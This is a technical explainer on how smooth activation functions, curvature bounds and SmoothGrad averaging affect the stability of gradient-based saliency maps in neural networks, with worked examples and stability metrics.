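# Smooth activation functions and the stability of gradient-based attributions

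## Gradient attributions and what it means for them to be stable

A gradient attribution explains one output of a neural network by giving each input feature a score, which is computed from the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores can be displayed as an image called a saliency map. Researchers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object or the background, and to inspect models in medicine and the natural sciences.

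Gradient attribution maps are known to be unstable in some cases. Two images that a person cannot tell apart, and that the network classifies identically, can produce very different maps. Part of the cause is the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit of the network. One proposed remedy is to make that function smooth.

### From a network to a map

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through the activation function. The last layer gives one score per class. Write f(x) for the score of the class under explanation, where x = (x₁, …, x_d) is the input. The plain gradient attribution is then

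a_i(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

which is the rate at which the score rises when feature i increases by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, delivers all d derivatives in one forward and one backward pass. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so nudging them one at a time would take as many extra forward passes. As Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain, the gradient replaces the network by its tangent plane at x, and the replacement is accurate only very close to x.

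Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

a_i(x) = x_i · ∂f(x)/∂x_i

For a linear model without a constant term, the product of each feature and the output's gradient with respect to it is that feature's exact contribution, and these products add up to the output. For other models, the products generally do not add up to the output.

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", often a black image:

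a_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Integrated Gradients scores feature i by multiplying the average gradient with respect to that feature, taken along the straight line from baseline x′ to input x, by the change in the feature. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is called completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows why the integral is useful with the example f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), at x = 1 with baseline 0. The output rises by 0.993, but the function has flattened out by x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. The plain gradient therefore makes the feature look irrelevant, while Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 0.993. In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each of which needs its own backward pass. The choice of baseline can also cause problems. With a black baseline, every black pixel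 scores zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

The image shown to the viewer has usually been processed further. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour channel. Mucsányi and colleagues describe one convention that sums their absolute values and another that keeps only the largest. Software may then clip the top one per cent of values so that a few outliers do not hide the rest. The stability score for the clipped, unsigned image may therefore differ from the score for the raw derivatives.

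### The activation functions

The most familiar activation is ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. It is continuous but has a kink at z = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus rounds off the kink, and its sharpness parameter β controls how tight the curve is. GELU and SiLU are also smooth. In the table, s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, and Φ and n are the distribution function and density of the standard normal.

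| Activation | Formula | Slope | Range of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 | only 0 or 1 |
| Softplus | (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz)) | s(βz) | between 0 and 1 |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | Φ(z) + z · n(z) | about −0.13 to 1.13 |
| SiLU | z · s(z) | s(z) + z · s(z)(1 − s(z)) | about −0.10 to 1.10 |

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU. The slope of softplus never changes faster than β/4 per unit of z. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit to bound how much an attribution can change. GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) dip slightly below zero for moderately negative z, so their slopes can be negative. *GmNet* (2025), a study of image networks, classes both as smooth, in contrast to ReLU-type functions, which have a kink.

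Classic convolutional image networks such as ResNet use ReLU. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) states that ReLU networks are still the most common kind for visual data. GELU is usual in transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and the Vision Transformer, and some newer convolutional networks also use it. SiLU appears in the EfficientNet image models and in the gated layers of many open-weight language models, such as the Llama family. Softplus is rare as a hidden activation in deployed networks, but it is convenient for experiments because one parameter adjusts it from very smooth to ReLU.

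Let f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) be a small network. At the input (1, 1.99), the sum inside the ReLU is 0.01, the output is 0.03 and the gradient is (6, −3). At (1, 2.01), the sum is −0.01, the output is 0 and the gradient is (0, 0). A step of 0.02 barely changes the output but reduces the attribution to zero. If softplus with β = 10 replaces ReLU, the same step changes the gradient only from about (3.15, −1.57) to (2.85, −1.43). But softplus also changes the function the network computes, raising the output at the first point from 0.03 to about 0.22.

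### Stable under what?

"Stable" is a claim about a map and about a change, and people mean at least three different changes by it.

The mildest perturbation is random noise in the input. Dombrowski and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of the pixel range, or roughly one to six steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Accuracy fell only a little, but the similarity between the attribution maps before and after the noise fell a good deal.

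In a harsher test, an adversary looks for a small perturbation that changes the map as much as possible while leaving the output almost unchanged. Earlier work that Dombrowski and colleagues build on went further and made the map reproduce a picture chosen by the attacker, with all class scores nearly unchanged. Such attacks also have practical motives. For example, a credit applicant could alter an input so that a decision appears to rest on a forbidden attribute.

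Stability under random noise is weak evidence that an attribution map will be stable under changes chosen by an adversary. Suppose a map reacts only to changes along one direction in input space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random step typically has only about 1/55 of its length (one over the square root of 3,072) in that direction, while an adversary can put the whole step there. A guarantee against every small change also covers noise of the same size, but the reverse is not true. This distinction is easy to miss in the literature. Dombrowski and colleagues derive worst-case bounds and write of "adversarially perturbed" inputs in their experiments, but the robustness test they describe there uses Gaussian noise.

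In the remaining sense, attributions are stable if they change little when the input stays fixed and the network changes. To test this, one can retrain the same architecture from a different random start, or train it further, to the same accuracy, and compare the maps for the same image. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, tested further training on three networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's maps from an early stage, when only its last part was being trained, with its maps after fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps under the attribution method LayerCAM, while DenseNet201 had the most stable maps under Grad-CAM++. Both methods use gradients at an inner layer instead of at the pixels, and further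 training changes a network less than retraining from a new random start, so the measurements do not carry over to input gradients under retraining. The change in ranking is still a good reason to distrust any claim that does not name an attribution method when it says a network "has stable explanations".

### How to measure it

Most measures compare two maps, a and b, of the same size. The Pearson correlation treats them as two lists of d numbers:

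r = Σ(a_i − ā)(b_i − b̄) / √( Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(b_i − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are the means. It is 1 when one map is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other (with a positive factor), and close to 0 when they have no linear relation.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from image processing, compares small windows of the two maps and averages the results. In each window it computes

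SSIM = (2 m_a m_b + c₁)(2 v_ab + c₂) / ( (m_a² + m_b² + c₁)(v_a + v_b + c₂) )

with m for the window's means, v_a and v_b for its variances, v_ab for the covariance, and two small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical maps score 1. Unlike Pearson correlation, SSIM depends on where the pixels lie: shuffle the pixels of both maps in the same way and r stays put, while SSIM can change.

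Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring features that two attribution maps share. It suits a user who looks only at the top-scoring features. Two unrelated maps over d features share k/d of their top features on average, so an overlap of 0.2 is twenty times what chance would give when k is one per cent of the features, but exactly what chance would give when k is a fifth of them.

The local Lipschitz estimate compares the change in the map with the change in the input that caused it:

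L(x) = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over inputs y within distance r of x

A related quantity, max-sensitivity, is the largest ‖a(y) − a(x)‖, without dividing by ‖y − x‖. In the two-input ReLU example, the step of 0.02 gives a ratio of about 335. Half the step across the same kink gives 671, and the ratio grows without bound as the step shrinks. With softplus at β = 10, the ratio for such steps stays near 17. A sampled estimate is only a lower bound on the maximum because it can't cover every y, so a poor search makes an attribution look more stable than it is. The estimate also depends on scale. Halving all the outputs of a network halves L without changing the ranking of the features. The estimate also can't compare two training runs, because the input does not change between them.

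These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Elangovan and Ting's main measure was the overlap between the highlighted regions, calculated as the area common to both divided by the area covered by either. For LayerCAM, the overlap was 0.777 for InceptionV3, 0.699 for DenseNet201 and 0.519 for ResNet50V2. They also report Pearson correlations for the same maps, which were 0.220, 0.368 and 0.403, reversing the order. The order also reverses for Grad-CAM++.

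### Why stability is not enough

An attribution method that ignores the network and always returns the same image, such as a bright blob in the middle, would be perfectly stable. Under noise, attack or retraining, its Pearson correlation and SSIM would both be 1, its top-k overlap would be complete, and its Lipschitz estimate would be 0. No method could score better on these metrics, but the image would give no information about any prediction.

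An attribution map that is the same at every input can still be correct. A linear model, for example, has the same gradient everywhere, and that gradient describes the model correctly. To tell whether a constant map is correct, one has to compare it with what the network computes. Agreement between the two is called faithfulness.

Guided backpropagation, which has been widely used, comes close to the blob. It blocks negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass and draws crisp outlines of objects. Its maps do depend on the input, but the outlines remained when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the method as close to an edge detector. The plain gradient changed markedly in the same test. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still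 mislead.

Measuring faithfulness directly is harder, because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. A common test deletes the top-scoring pixels and watches how fast the class score falls, but an image full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and the holes themselves can push the prediction around. Another measure, infidelity, draws random perturbations I, uses the map to predict the change in the output, and averages the squared error:

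E[ ( Σ I_i a_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

How well the gradient does by this measure depends on the size of the perturbation I. For tiny perturbations it does very well, since it is the derivative. For larger ones a smoothed gradient can do better. Sarpong and Commey report a result of Yeh and colleagues that smoothing a map over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, no less faithful by this measure. So stability and faithfulness need not conflict, and whether they do depends on whether the user wants to know about the network at x or about its average behaviour around x.

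Mehrpanah and colleagues take the stricter view that if a ReLU network reacts sharply to single pixels, a grainy map is accurate, and a method that removes the grain is describing a different function, which they call a surrogate. They measure grain by expected frequency (EF), the mean spatial frequency of a map. Their proxy for lost faithfulness is the explanation gap (ΔEF), the absolute difference in EF between a method's map and the plain gradient. This proxy is coarse because two maps can be equally grainy but highlight entirely different things, so a gap of zero doesn't guarantee that a method is faithful.

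The best-known way to steady a gradient is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at N noisy copies of the input and so requires N backward passes instead of one. A smooth activation function is meant to give a steadier gradient from a single pass. If it is put into a network after training, the function being explained differs slightly from the deployed one, as with the 0.22 and the 0.03 above. Training with it from the start avoids this mismatch but may change the network's accuracy and the compute needed for training. Can one pass through a smooth network replace many noisy passes, and are the drawbacks smaller?

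## Why kinks make gradients jump, and how curvature limits the change

When the sum z inside a single unit moves from −0.05 to 0.05, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of softplus climbs from 0.378 to 0.622 at β = 10, and changes by only about 0.025 at β = 1. The output rises by exactly 0.05 in all three cases, but the changes in slope differ widely, and gradient attributions are built from slopes.

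The slope of softplus still rises from 0 to 1, but it does so gradually over a band of z values. It goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over a width of about 4.4/β, which is 0.44 for β = 10 and 4.4 for β = 1. An input change that moves z all the way across this band changes the slope nearly as much as it would with ReLU. Softplus therefore helps against input changes that move z by a small amount compared with the band's width. The weights determine how far a given input change moves z.

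Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a network with one unit, f(x) = σ(w·x), where σ is the activation and w the list of weights. The gradient is σ′(w·x) w, so between inputs x and y it changes by the difference in slope times w. The slope changes by at most the largest value of |σ″|, the second derivative, times the step in z. That step is at most ‖w‖ · ‖y − x‖. Together:

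‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|σ″| · ‖w‖² · ‖y − x‖

The weights enter squared because they enlarge both the step in z and the gradient. For the two-input network 3 · softplus(2x₁ − x₂) with β = 10, the bound is 3 · 2.5 · 5 = 37.5 per unit of input change. The step across the kink in the earlier example gave only about 17 because it changed x₂ alone, and the gradient changes most for a step along w. For ReLU, the second derivative has no finite maximum, so the formula gives no bound.

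Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a line, but this does not always prevent jumps in the scores. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the ReLU version of the same network gets the scores (6, −5.97) at (1, 1.99) and (0, 0) at (1, 2.01). Both lines start on the kink and then stay on one side of it, so the slope is constant along each line and averaging does not change it. If the baseline lies well to one side, the scores change gradually as the input crosses the kink. Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for Integrated Gradients too. One term depends on the curvature and grows with the distance from the baseline. Another depends on the largest slope and remains even when the curvature is zero, because the method multiplies by the feature's value.

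### Many kinks at once

In a deep ReLU network, every unit has a kink somewhere in input space, and the kinks divide that space into regions. Inside a region the network is linear, so the gradient is constant. At the border between regions the gradient jumps. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, where a path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on. When a unit switches off, every path through it drops out of the sum, so the size of the jump depends on what those paths contributed.

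In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) showed this effect in deep networks before training. They gave random weights to networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer, then computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which the value at one point doesn't help predict the value at the next.

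They explain this by counting paths through the network. With random weights of mean zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer halves the shared fraction, so after L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers. This assumption describes a typical pair of distinct inputs, but nearly identical inputs share almost all their active units, so the formula does not apply to arbitrarily small steps.

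Residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, do much better. In the same analysis, the correlation falls only as about 1/√L when the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why deep networks are hard to train, and their analysis applies to the random starting weights. They expect the shattering to lessen during training. Their finding therefore explains why depth pushes ReLU gradients towards noise, but it can't be used to predict how noisy a trained classifier's map will be.

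Mehrpanah and colleagues regard the grain in a ReLU network's gradient map as accurate. They support this view by comparing two spectra, which break a signal into slow and fast variation. One describes the network's output as pixel values change, and the other describes the gradient map across the image. For data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, they prove that the high-frequency ends of the two spectra rise and fall together. They also show that replacing ReLU with a Gaussian-blurred version before training makes the high-frequency end of the network's own spectrum fall off faster. The proof uses a linear approximation of the network around a sharp change, so it applies to the fine grain and does not establish which pixels get high scores.

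### A bound from the Hessian

For a whole network, the Hessian H(x) takes the place of σ″. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the derivative for feature i changes as feature j increases. Follow a path γ(t) through input space from x to y. At each moment the gradient changes at the rate H(γ(t)) γ′(t), where γ′(t) is the velocity along the path, and adding up these changes gives

∇f(y) − ∇f(x) = ∫ H(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt

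If the norm of the Hessian never exceeds H* along the path, it follows that

‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ H* · (length of the path)

The shortest path from x to y is a straight line, so the path length can be ‖y − x‖. Dombrowski and colleagues use this bound with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The largest absolute eigenvalue would also work, and it is never greater than the Frobenius norm.

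Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, give a local bound based on the eigenvalue. Within distance r of x, the gradient changes by at most r times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at x. This needs only one Hessian, but it relies on a first-order approximation and fails if the curvature nearby differs much from the curvature at x. They state the bound for twice-differentiable functions, and it can't be relied on for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its Hessian is zero at almost every input, and the formula would therefore give zero change in the gradient even when x is very close to a kink.

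In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) perturbed images to make their attribution maps reproduce a chosen picture. They searched for the perturbations by gradient descent, which needs second derivatives, and these vanish for ReLU. They therefore replaced ReLU with softplus during the search, gradually raising β from 10 to 100 for most attribution methods. The finished images still worked on the original ReLU network, whose instability comes from kinks that a Hessian computed at a single input does not detect.

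The path integral can still handle ReLU if one treats its second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike with area 1. The integral then picks up one jump for each kink that the path crosses. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate this with

f(x) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

and a path along which f stays constant. At the start only the second unit is on and the gradient is (0.71, −0.71). In the middle both are on and it is (1.41, 0). At the end only the first is on and it is (0.71, 0.71). For a general fully connected ReLU network and a path of constant output, they bound the squared change in the gradient by a sum with one term per kink, each term being the product of the squared weight norms of all the layers. The bound is finite, but it does not shrink with the step. One kink very close to x contributes its whole term.

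### What the layers contribute

For smooth activations, the same paper bounds the Hessian through the parts of the network. Let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices of a fully connected network with L layers, and let S₁ and S₂ be the largest absolute values of the activation's first and second derivatives. Then

‖H‖ ≤ S₂ · Σ_{m=1}^{L} S₁^(L+m−2) · ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_m‖² · ‖W_{m+1}‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖

Each term in the sum comes from the curvature of the activation function in one layer, m. A second derivative involves two small changes to the input. Both pass through the weights of layers 1 to m before the curvature combines them, so those weights appear twice in the term. The combined effect then passes through the remaining layers to the output, so their weights appear once. With one layer, the formula reduces to the single-unit bound above.

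Softplus has S₁ = 1 and S₂ = β/4, so lowering β from 10 to 1 reduces the bound to a tenth if the weights stay the same. The weights matter even more, because their norms multiply across layers. Doubling the norm of the first layer alone makes every term in the bound four times as large.

Constraining the weights can make the bound grow more slowly with depth. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) considers 1-Lipschitz layers, whose output never changes by more than their input. The products of norms then disappear, and the bound on the network's curvature becomes the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. Doubling the number of layers of the same kind doubles this bound, whereas products of norms above 1 would grow exponentially with depth.

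### Moving along a surface of equal output

For attacks that leave the output unchanged, the 2019 paper has a theorem of its own. All inputs with the same output f(x) = c form a surface in input space, much as all points at the same height form a contour line on a map of a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface, so if it turns sharply over a short distance, the surface must bend sharply there. The theorem uses the gradient scaled to length 1, n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, and holds for softplus networks:

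‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

Here p and q are two nearby inputs on the surface, and d(p, q) is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between them along the surface.

The proof first bounds the Hessian by β times a constant that depends on the weights. Dividing the Hessian by the length of the gradient gives the curvature of the surface, up to sign. The largest curvature limits how fast n can turn, and adding up the turning along the shortest route gives the result. The constant C is therefore divided by c₀, the gradient's smallest length on the relevant part of the surface. If the gradient almost vanishes somewhere, C becomes huge and the guarantee becomes very weak.

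Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the geodesic distance can be far greater than the straight-line distance. Two nearly identical images may be far apart along a strongly folded surface, in which case the theorem allows their maps to be very different. Their 2020 bound lets the path leave the surface and the output change slightly.

The two bounds also measure different things. The 2019 theorem concerns the direction of the gradient, and so the relative importance of the pixels. In a network with one unit, the gradient always has the direction of w, except where it is zero, so there would be no change in the opening example by this measure. The map's direction can change only when several units with different weights contribute to it. The 2020 bound also covers changes in the gradient's length, but like the local Lipschitz estimate, it depends on the scale of the network's outputs.

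### How curved the common activations are

If S₁ and S₂ control the bound, we can compare the common smooth activations by these two numbers. Each activation's second derivative is largest at z = 0.

| Activation | Second derivative at z = 0 | Largest slope | Softplus β with the same second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| SiLU | 0.50 | about 1.10 | 2 |
| GELU | about 0.80 | about 1.13 | about 3.2 |
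| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 10 |
| ReLU | undefined | 1 | infinite |

By this measure, GELU bends about three times as sharply as softplus with β = 1 and about a third as sharply as softplus with β = 10. The values depend on the scale of z. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) note in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* that replacing s(z) with s(αz) in the formula for SiLU changes the second derivative at zero to α/2.

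Slopes above 1 weaken the bound further, because S₁ is raised to a power that grows with depth. In a fully connected network of 12 layers, the highest power is 22, and 1.13²² is nearly 15. This extreme case assumes that every unit sits where GELU is steepest, at z of about 1.4. In a real network, the units are spread over many values of z, and a large share have slopes well below 1.

For two layers, there is an exact formula, which Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, use to connect the activation with the network. For f(x) = v · σ(Wx), where w_k is the list of weights into hidden unit k and v_k the weight out of it,

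H(x) = Σ_k v_k · σ″(w_k·x) · w_k w_kᵀ

Every unit adds its own curvature, weighted by v_k. Singla and colleagues rank GELU, Mish (a similar smooth function) and SiLU in descending order of largest second derivative. They trained ResNet-18 image networks to withstand adversarial inputs and found that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was higher for activations with more curvature. This supports the link between activation and Hessian in a network much deeper than the formula covers, though only under that kind of training.

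### How loose the bounds are

The two-layer formula also shows why the general bound greatly overstates the change. The bound assumes that every unit is at its point of greatest curvature. With softplus at β = 10, the second derivative is 2.5 at z = 0 but less than 0.07 at z = 0.5, so most units contribute little at any given input. The outgoing weights v_k also differ in sign, so the contributions of different units partly cancel. The norms in the bound also overstate how much a layer amplifies its input. For example, a layer of 100 units that copies its input unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10.

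The CIFAR-10 networks of Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate the gap between the bound and the measured curvature. With β = 10 and no weight decay (the usual training penalty on large weights), the average weight norm was 30 and the average Hessian norm, estimated by sampling, was 504. Six layers with a norm of 30 each would put the largest term of the bound above 10¹⁶. The theorem covers fully connected layers, and writing the convolutions as full matrices would raise the figure further. A bound this large does not rule out any change that could happen to an image's map, so it cannot certify that a particular network's map is stable. A network with a lower bound also need not have more stable maps. The bound is still useful for identifying which quantities to reduce.

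Those networks also contain two max-pooling layers, which the theorem does not cover. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the derivative jumps when a different value becomes the largest. Some kinks therefore remain even after softplus has replaced every ReLU.

### Why a small β can be undone

The bound falls with β only if the weights stay the same, and nothing in the mathematics forces them to. Softplus functions with different β are rescaled copies of one another:

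softplus_10(z) = (1/10) · softplus_1(10z)

Suppose a network uses softplus with β = 10, and we want the same outputs with β = 1. We first multiply the first layer's weights and constants by 10. Each sum in that layer is then ten times as large, and by the identity above, so is each output. In the middle layers, we keep the weights and multiply the constants by 10, so the sums and outputs there are also ten times as large. Finally, we divide the output layer's weights by 10 and keep its constants. Dombrowski and colleagues give this substitution for any pair of β values.

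In the small network, the function 3 · softplus_10(2x₁ − x₂) is identical to 0.3 · softplus_1(20x₁ − 10x₂). The activation in the second form has a tenth of the curvature, but the rescaled weights offset the reduction. The gradient at (1, 1.99) is still about (3.15, −1.57), and the bound is still 0.3 · 0.25 · 500 = 37.5.

So a network with β = 1 can compute everything that a network with β = 10 can, with the same attribution maps and the same instability. With large enough weights, it can approximate a ReLU network as closely as one likes. Training could produce such weights, but it did not in the experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues. When they trained networks from scratch without weight decay, the average weight norm went from 30.0 at β = 10 to 27.8 at β = 1, while the Hessian norm fell from 504 to 59. This is a factor of 8.5, close to the factor of 10 that the bound gives for fixed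 weights. If training had compensated for the smaller β, the first layer's weights would have grown tenfold and the Hessian norm would have stayed the same. In all the trained networks they plotted, the largest weights were in layer 5, unlike in the networks they had converted by hand.

This is reassuring, but it comes from one small architecture trained for at most 200 epochs (passes through the training data). A longer run, or a task that rewards sharp transitions, could increase the weights further. Weight decay discourages this growth, since first-layer weights that are ten times as large carry a hundred times the penalty. In networks with batch normalisation, the scale of the preceding weights has no effect, but the normalisation layer's learned scaling factor can have the same effect as larger weights, so it needs monitoring too.

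A differentiable activation can therefore still change slope very abruptly. Softplus with β = 1,000 is differentiable everywhere, but its slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within a band of z less than 0.005 wide. Curvature also matters in studies of adversarial robustness, which concerns the stability of predictions. Yu and colleagues trained networks with three families of smooth activations and plotted accuracy under attack against the activation's largest second derivative. The three curves nearly coincided for values below 15, so the amount of curvature mattered more than the formula. Singla and colleagues got the regularising effect of low curvature even from LeakyReLU, which has a kink but a smaller difference between its two slopes than ReLU. The kink is still a problem for attributions, because crossing it makes the gradient jump, however small the step.

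There is also a limit to how small β can usefully be, because softplus equals 0.69/β at z = 0, which is 6.9 for β = 0.1. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this offset grows when softplus functions are applied in sequence. After n of them, an input of 0 becomes ln(n + 1)/β, which is about 24 for β = 0.1 and ten layers. To remove the offset, the paper uses centred softplus, which shifts the function to be 0 at z = 0 without changing its slopes.

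The shift does not stop the network from becoming linear as β approaches 0, because the slope still approaches 1/2 everywhere. The network's maps are then perfectly stable, but it classifies images poorly. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, accuracy under attack rose until the activation's largest second derivative reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then declined. For softplus, that range corresponds to a β between 16 and 40, which is much sharper than GELU. They trained each setting only once and did not examine attributions, so the best β for a stable map may lie elsewhere.

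## Averaging gradients over noisy inputs

Averaging a gradient over many slightly different inputs also makes it steadier, without changing the network's weights or activation functions. To motivate this, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph a very short way in a random direction in input space and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the pixel's red, green and blue derivatives varied widely relative to the largest derivative in the map. They conjectured that much of the visual noise in saliency maps comes from such fluctuations and means little. If so, an average over nearby inputs would describe the network better than the gradient at one input.

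### The algorithm

SmoothGrad needs a noise level σ and a number of samples N. For an input x, the steps are:

1. Make N copies of x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value of every copy.
2. Compute the gradient of the same class score at each copy.
3. Average the N gradients, feature by feature.

As a formula, with ε_k for the noise in copy k:

a(x) = (1/N) · Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

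Researchers usually state σ as a share of the pixel range. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Smilkov and colleagues found that 10 to 20 per cent gave clean maps that kept the structure of the image, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. Wang and colleagues also used 50 samples, with 10 per cent noise for small images and 20 per cent for ImageNet, where more noise gave better-looking maps. Twenty per cent is 51 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, so the noisy copies look grainy. Dombrowski and colleagues tested stability with noise of only one to six steps.

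These settings are based on visual judgement. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, especially when the object stood against a uniform background. They did not score the maps, and they acknowledged that SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for a reason other than the one they proposed, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

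### The function behind the average

With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of another function, the network's average output over noisy copies of the input:

f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ]

∇f_σ(x) = E[ ∇f(x + ε) ]

Moving x slightly moves every noisy copy of it by the same amount, so the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients at those copies. ReLU kinks don't affect this result, because a random copy has zero probability of landing exactly on one. Wang and colleagues prove this identity and describe the average output, f_σ, as the convolution of f with the noise distribution. If f had only two input variables, this would be a Gaussian blur of its output surface. The blur acts across the space of possible images, not on the image itself or the attribution map.

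Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the expected SmoothGrad map equals the weights of the linear model that best fits the network's outputs at the noisy copies of the input. So the map describes the linear trend of the output over a neighbourhood whose size depends on σ.

That makes f_σ a surrogate network. In the earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the deployed network outputs 0.03 at (1, 1.99), while f_σ outputs about 0.28 with σ = 0.1. SmoothGrad does not change the deployed network, but it shows the gradient of a function with different outputs, as happens when softplus replaces ReLU.

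The identity requires signed gradients. Suppose the output is |z|, which two ReLU units can compute as ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). At z = 0, half the noisy copies have slope 1 and half have slope −1. The signed average is 0, which is correct for f_σ because the blurred curve is flat there. The average of the absolute values is 1, however many samples one takes. Averaging absolute values gives a high score to any feature whose derivative fluctuates strongly, even if the fluctuations cancel.

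Taking the absolute value after averaging only discards the sign. Smilkov and colleagues treat this as a display choice that made ImageNet maps clearer, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one give derivatives of opposite sign. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a version with two other common steps, keeping every noisy copy within the valid pixel range and averaging normalised maps. Both steps are reasonable, but the result is no longer the gradient of f_σ.

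### One unit under noise

For a single ReLU unit, one can work out the average exactly. Let z be the sum inside the unit, and let σ here be the standard deviation of the noise in z. A noisy copy has slope 1 if z plus the noise is positive and slope 0 otherwise. The expected slope is therefore the probability of a positive sum:

E[slope] = Φ(z/σ)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The jump from 0 to 1 has become a gradual rise, which goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over a width of about 2.6σ. A weight vector w turns input noise of size σ into noise of size σ‖w‖ in z, so the same input noise smooths units with large weights over a wider band of z.

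With N samples, the estimated slope is the share of copies in which the unit is on. Its standard error is

√( Φ(z/σ) · (1 − Φ(z/σ)) / N )

The error is largest at the kink, where each copy is as likely to be on as off and the formula becomes 0.5/√N. Two runs with fresh noise have independent errors, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times as large.

| Samples N | Standard error of the slope at the kink | Standard deviation of the difference between two runs |
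|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 2,500 samples, 50 times the usual number. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for whole networks with bounded gradients. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, but the required number grows only logarithmically with the number of input features.

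### Two runs on the same image

Because of sampling error, SmoothGrad can give different maps for the same image and network. In the two-input example with σ = 0.1, the expected gradient is (3.11, −1.55) at (1, 1.99) and (2.89, −1.45) at (1, 2.01). These values are close to those of softplus with β = 10, and the large jump across the kink is gone. But with 50 samples, the first component has a standard error of 0.42, twice the difference of 0.21 between the two inputs. About 400 samples are needed to reduce the run-to-run standard deviation to 0.21.

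For a map with many pixels, suppose the derivative at a typical pixel has variance s² across noisy copies, and the true averages have variance V across the pixels. The Pearson correlation between two runs is then roughly

r = V / (V + s²/N)

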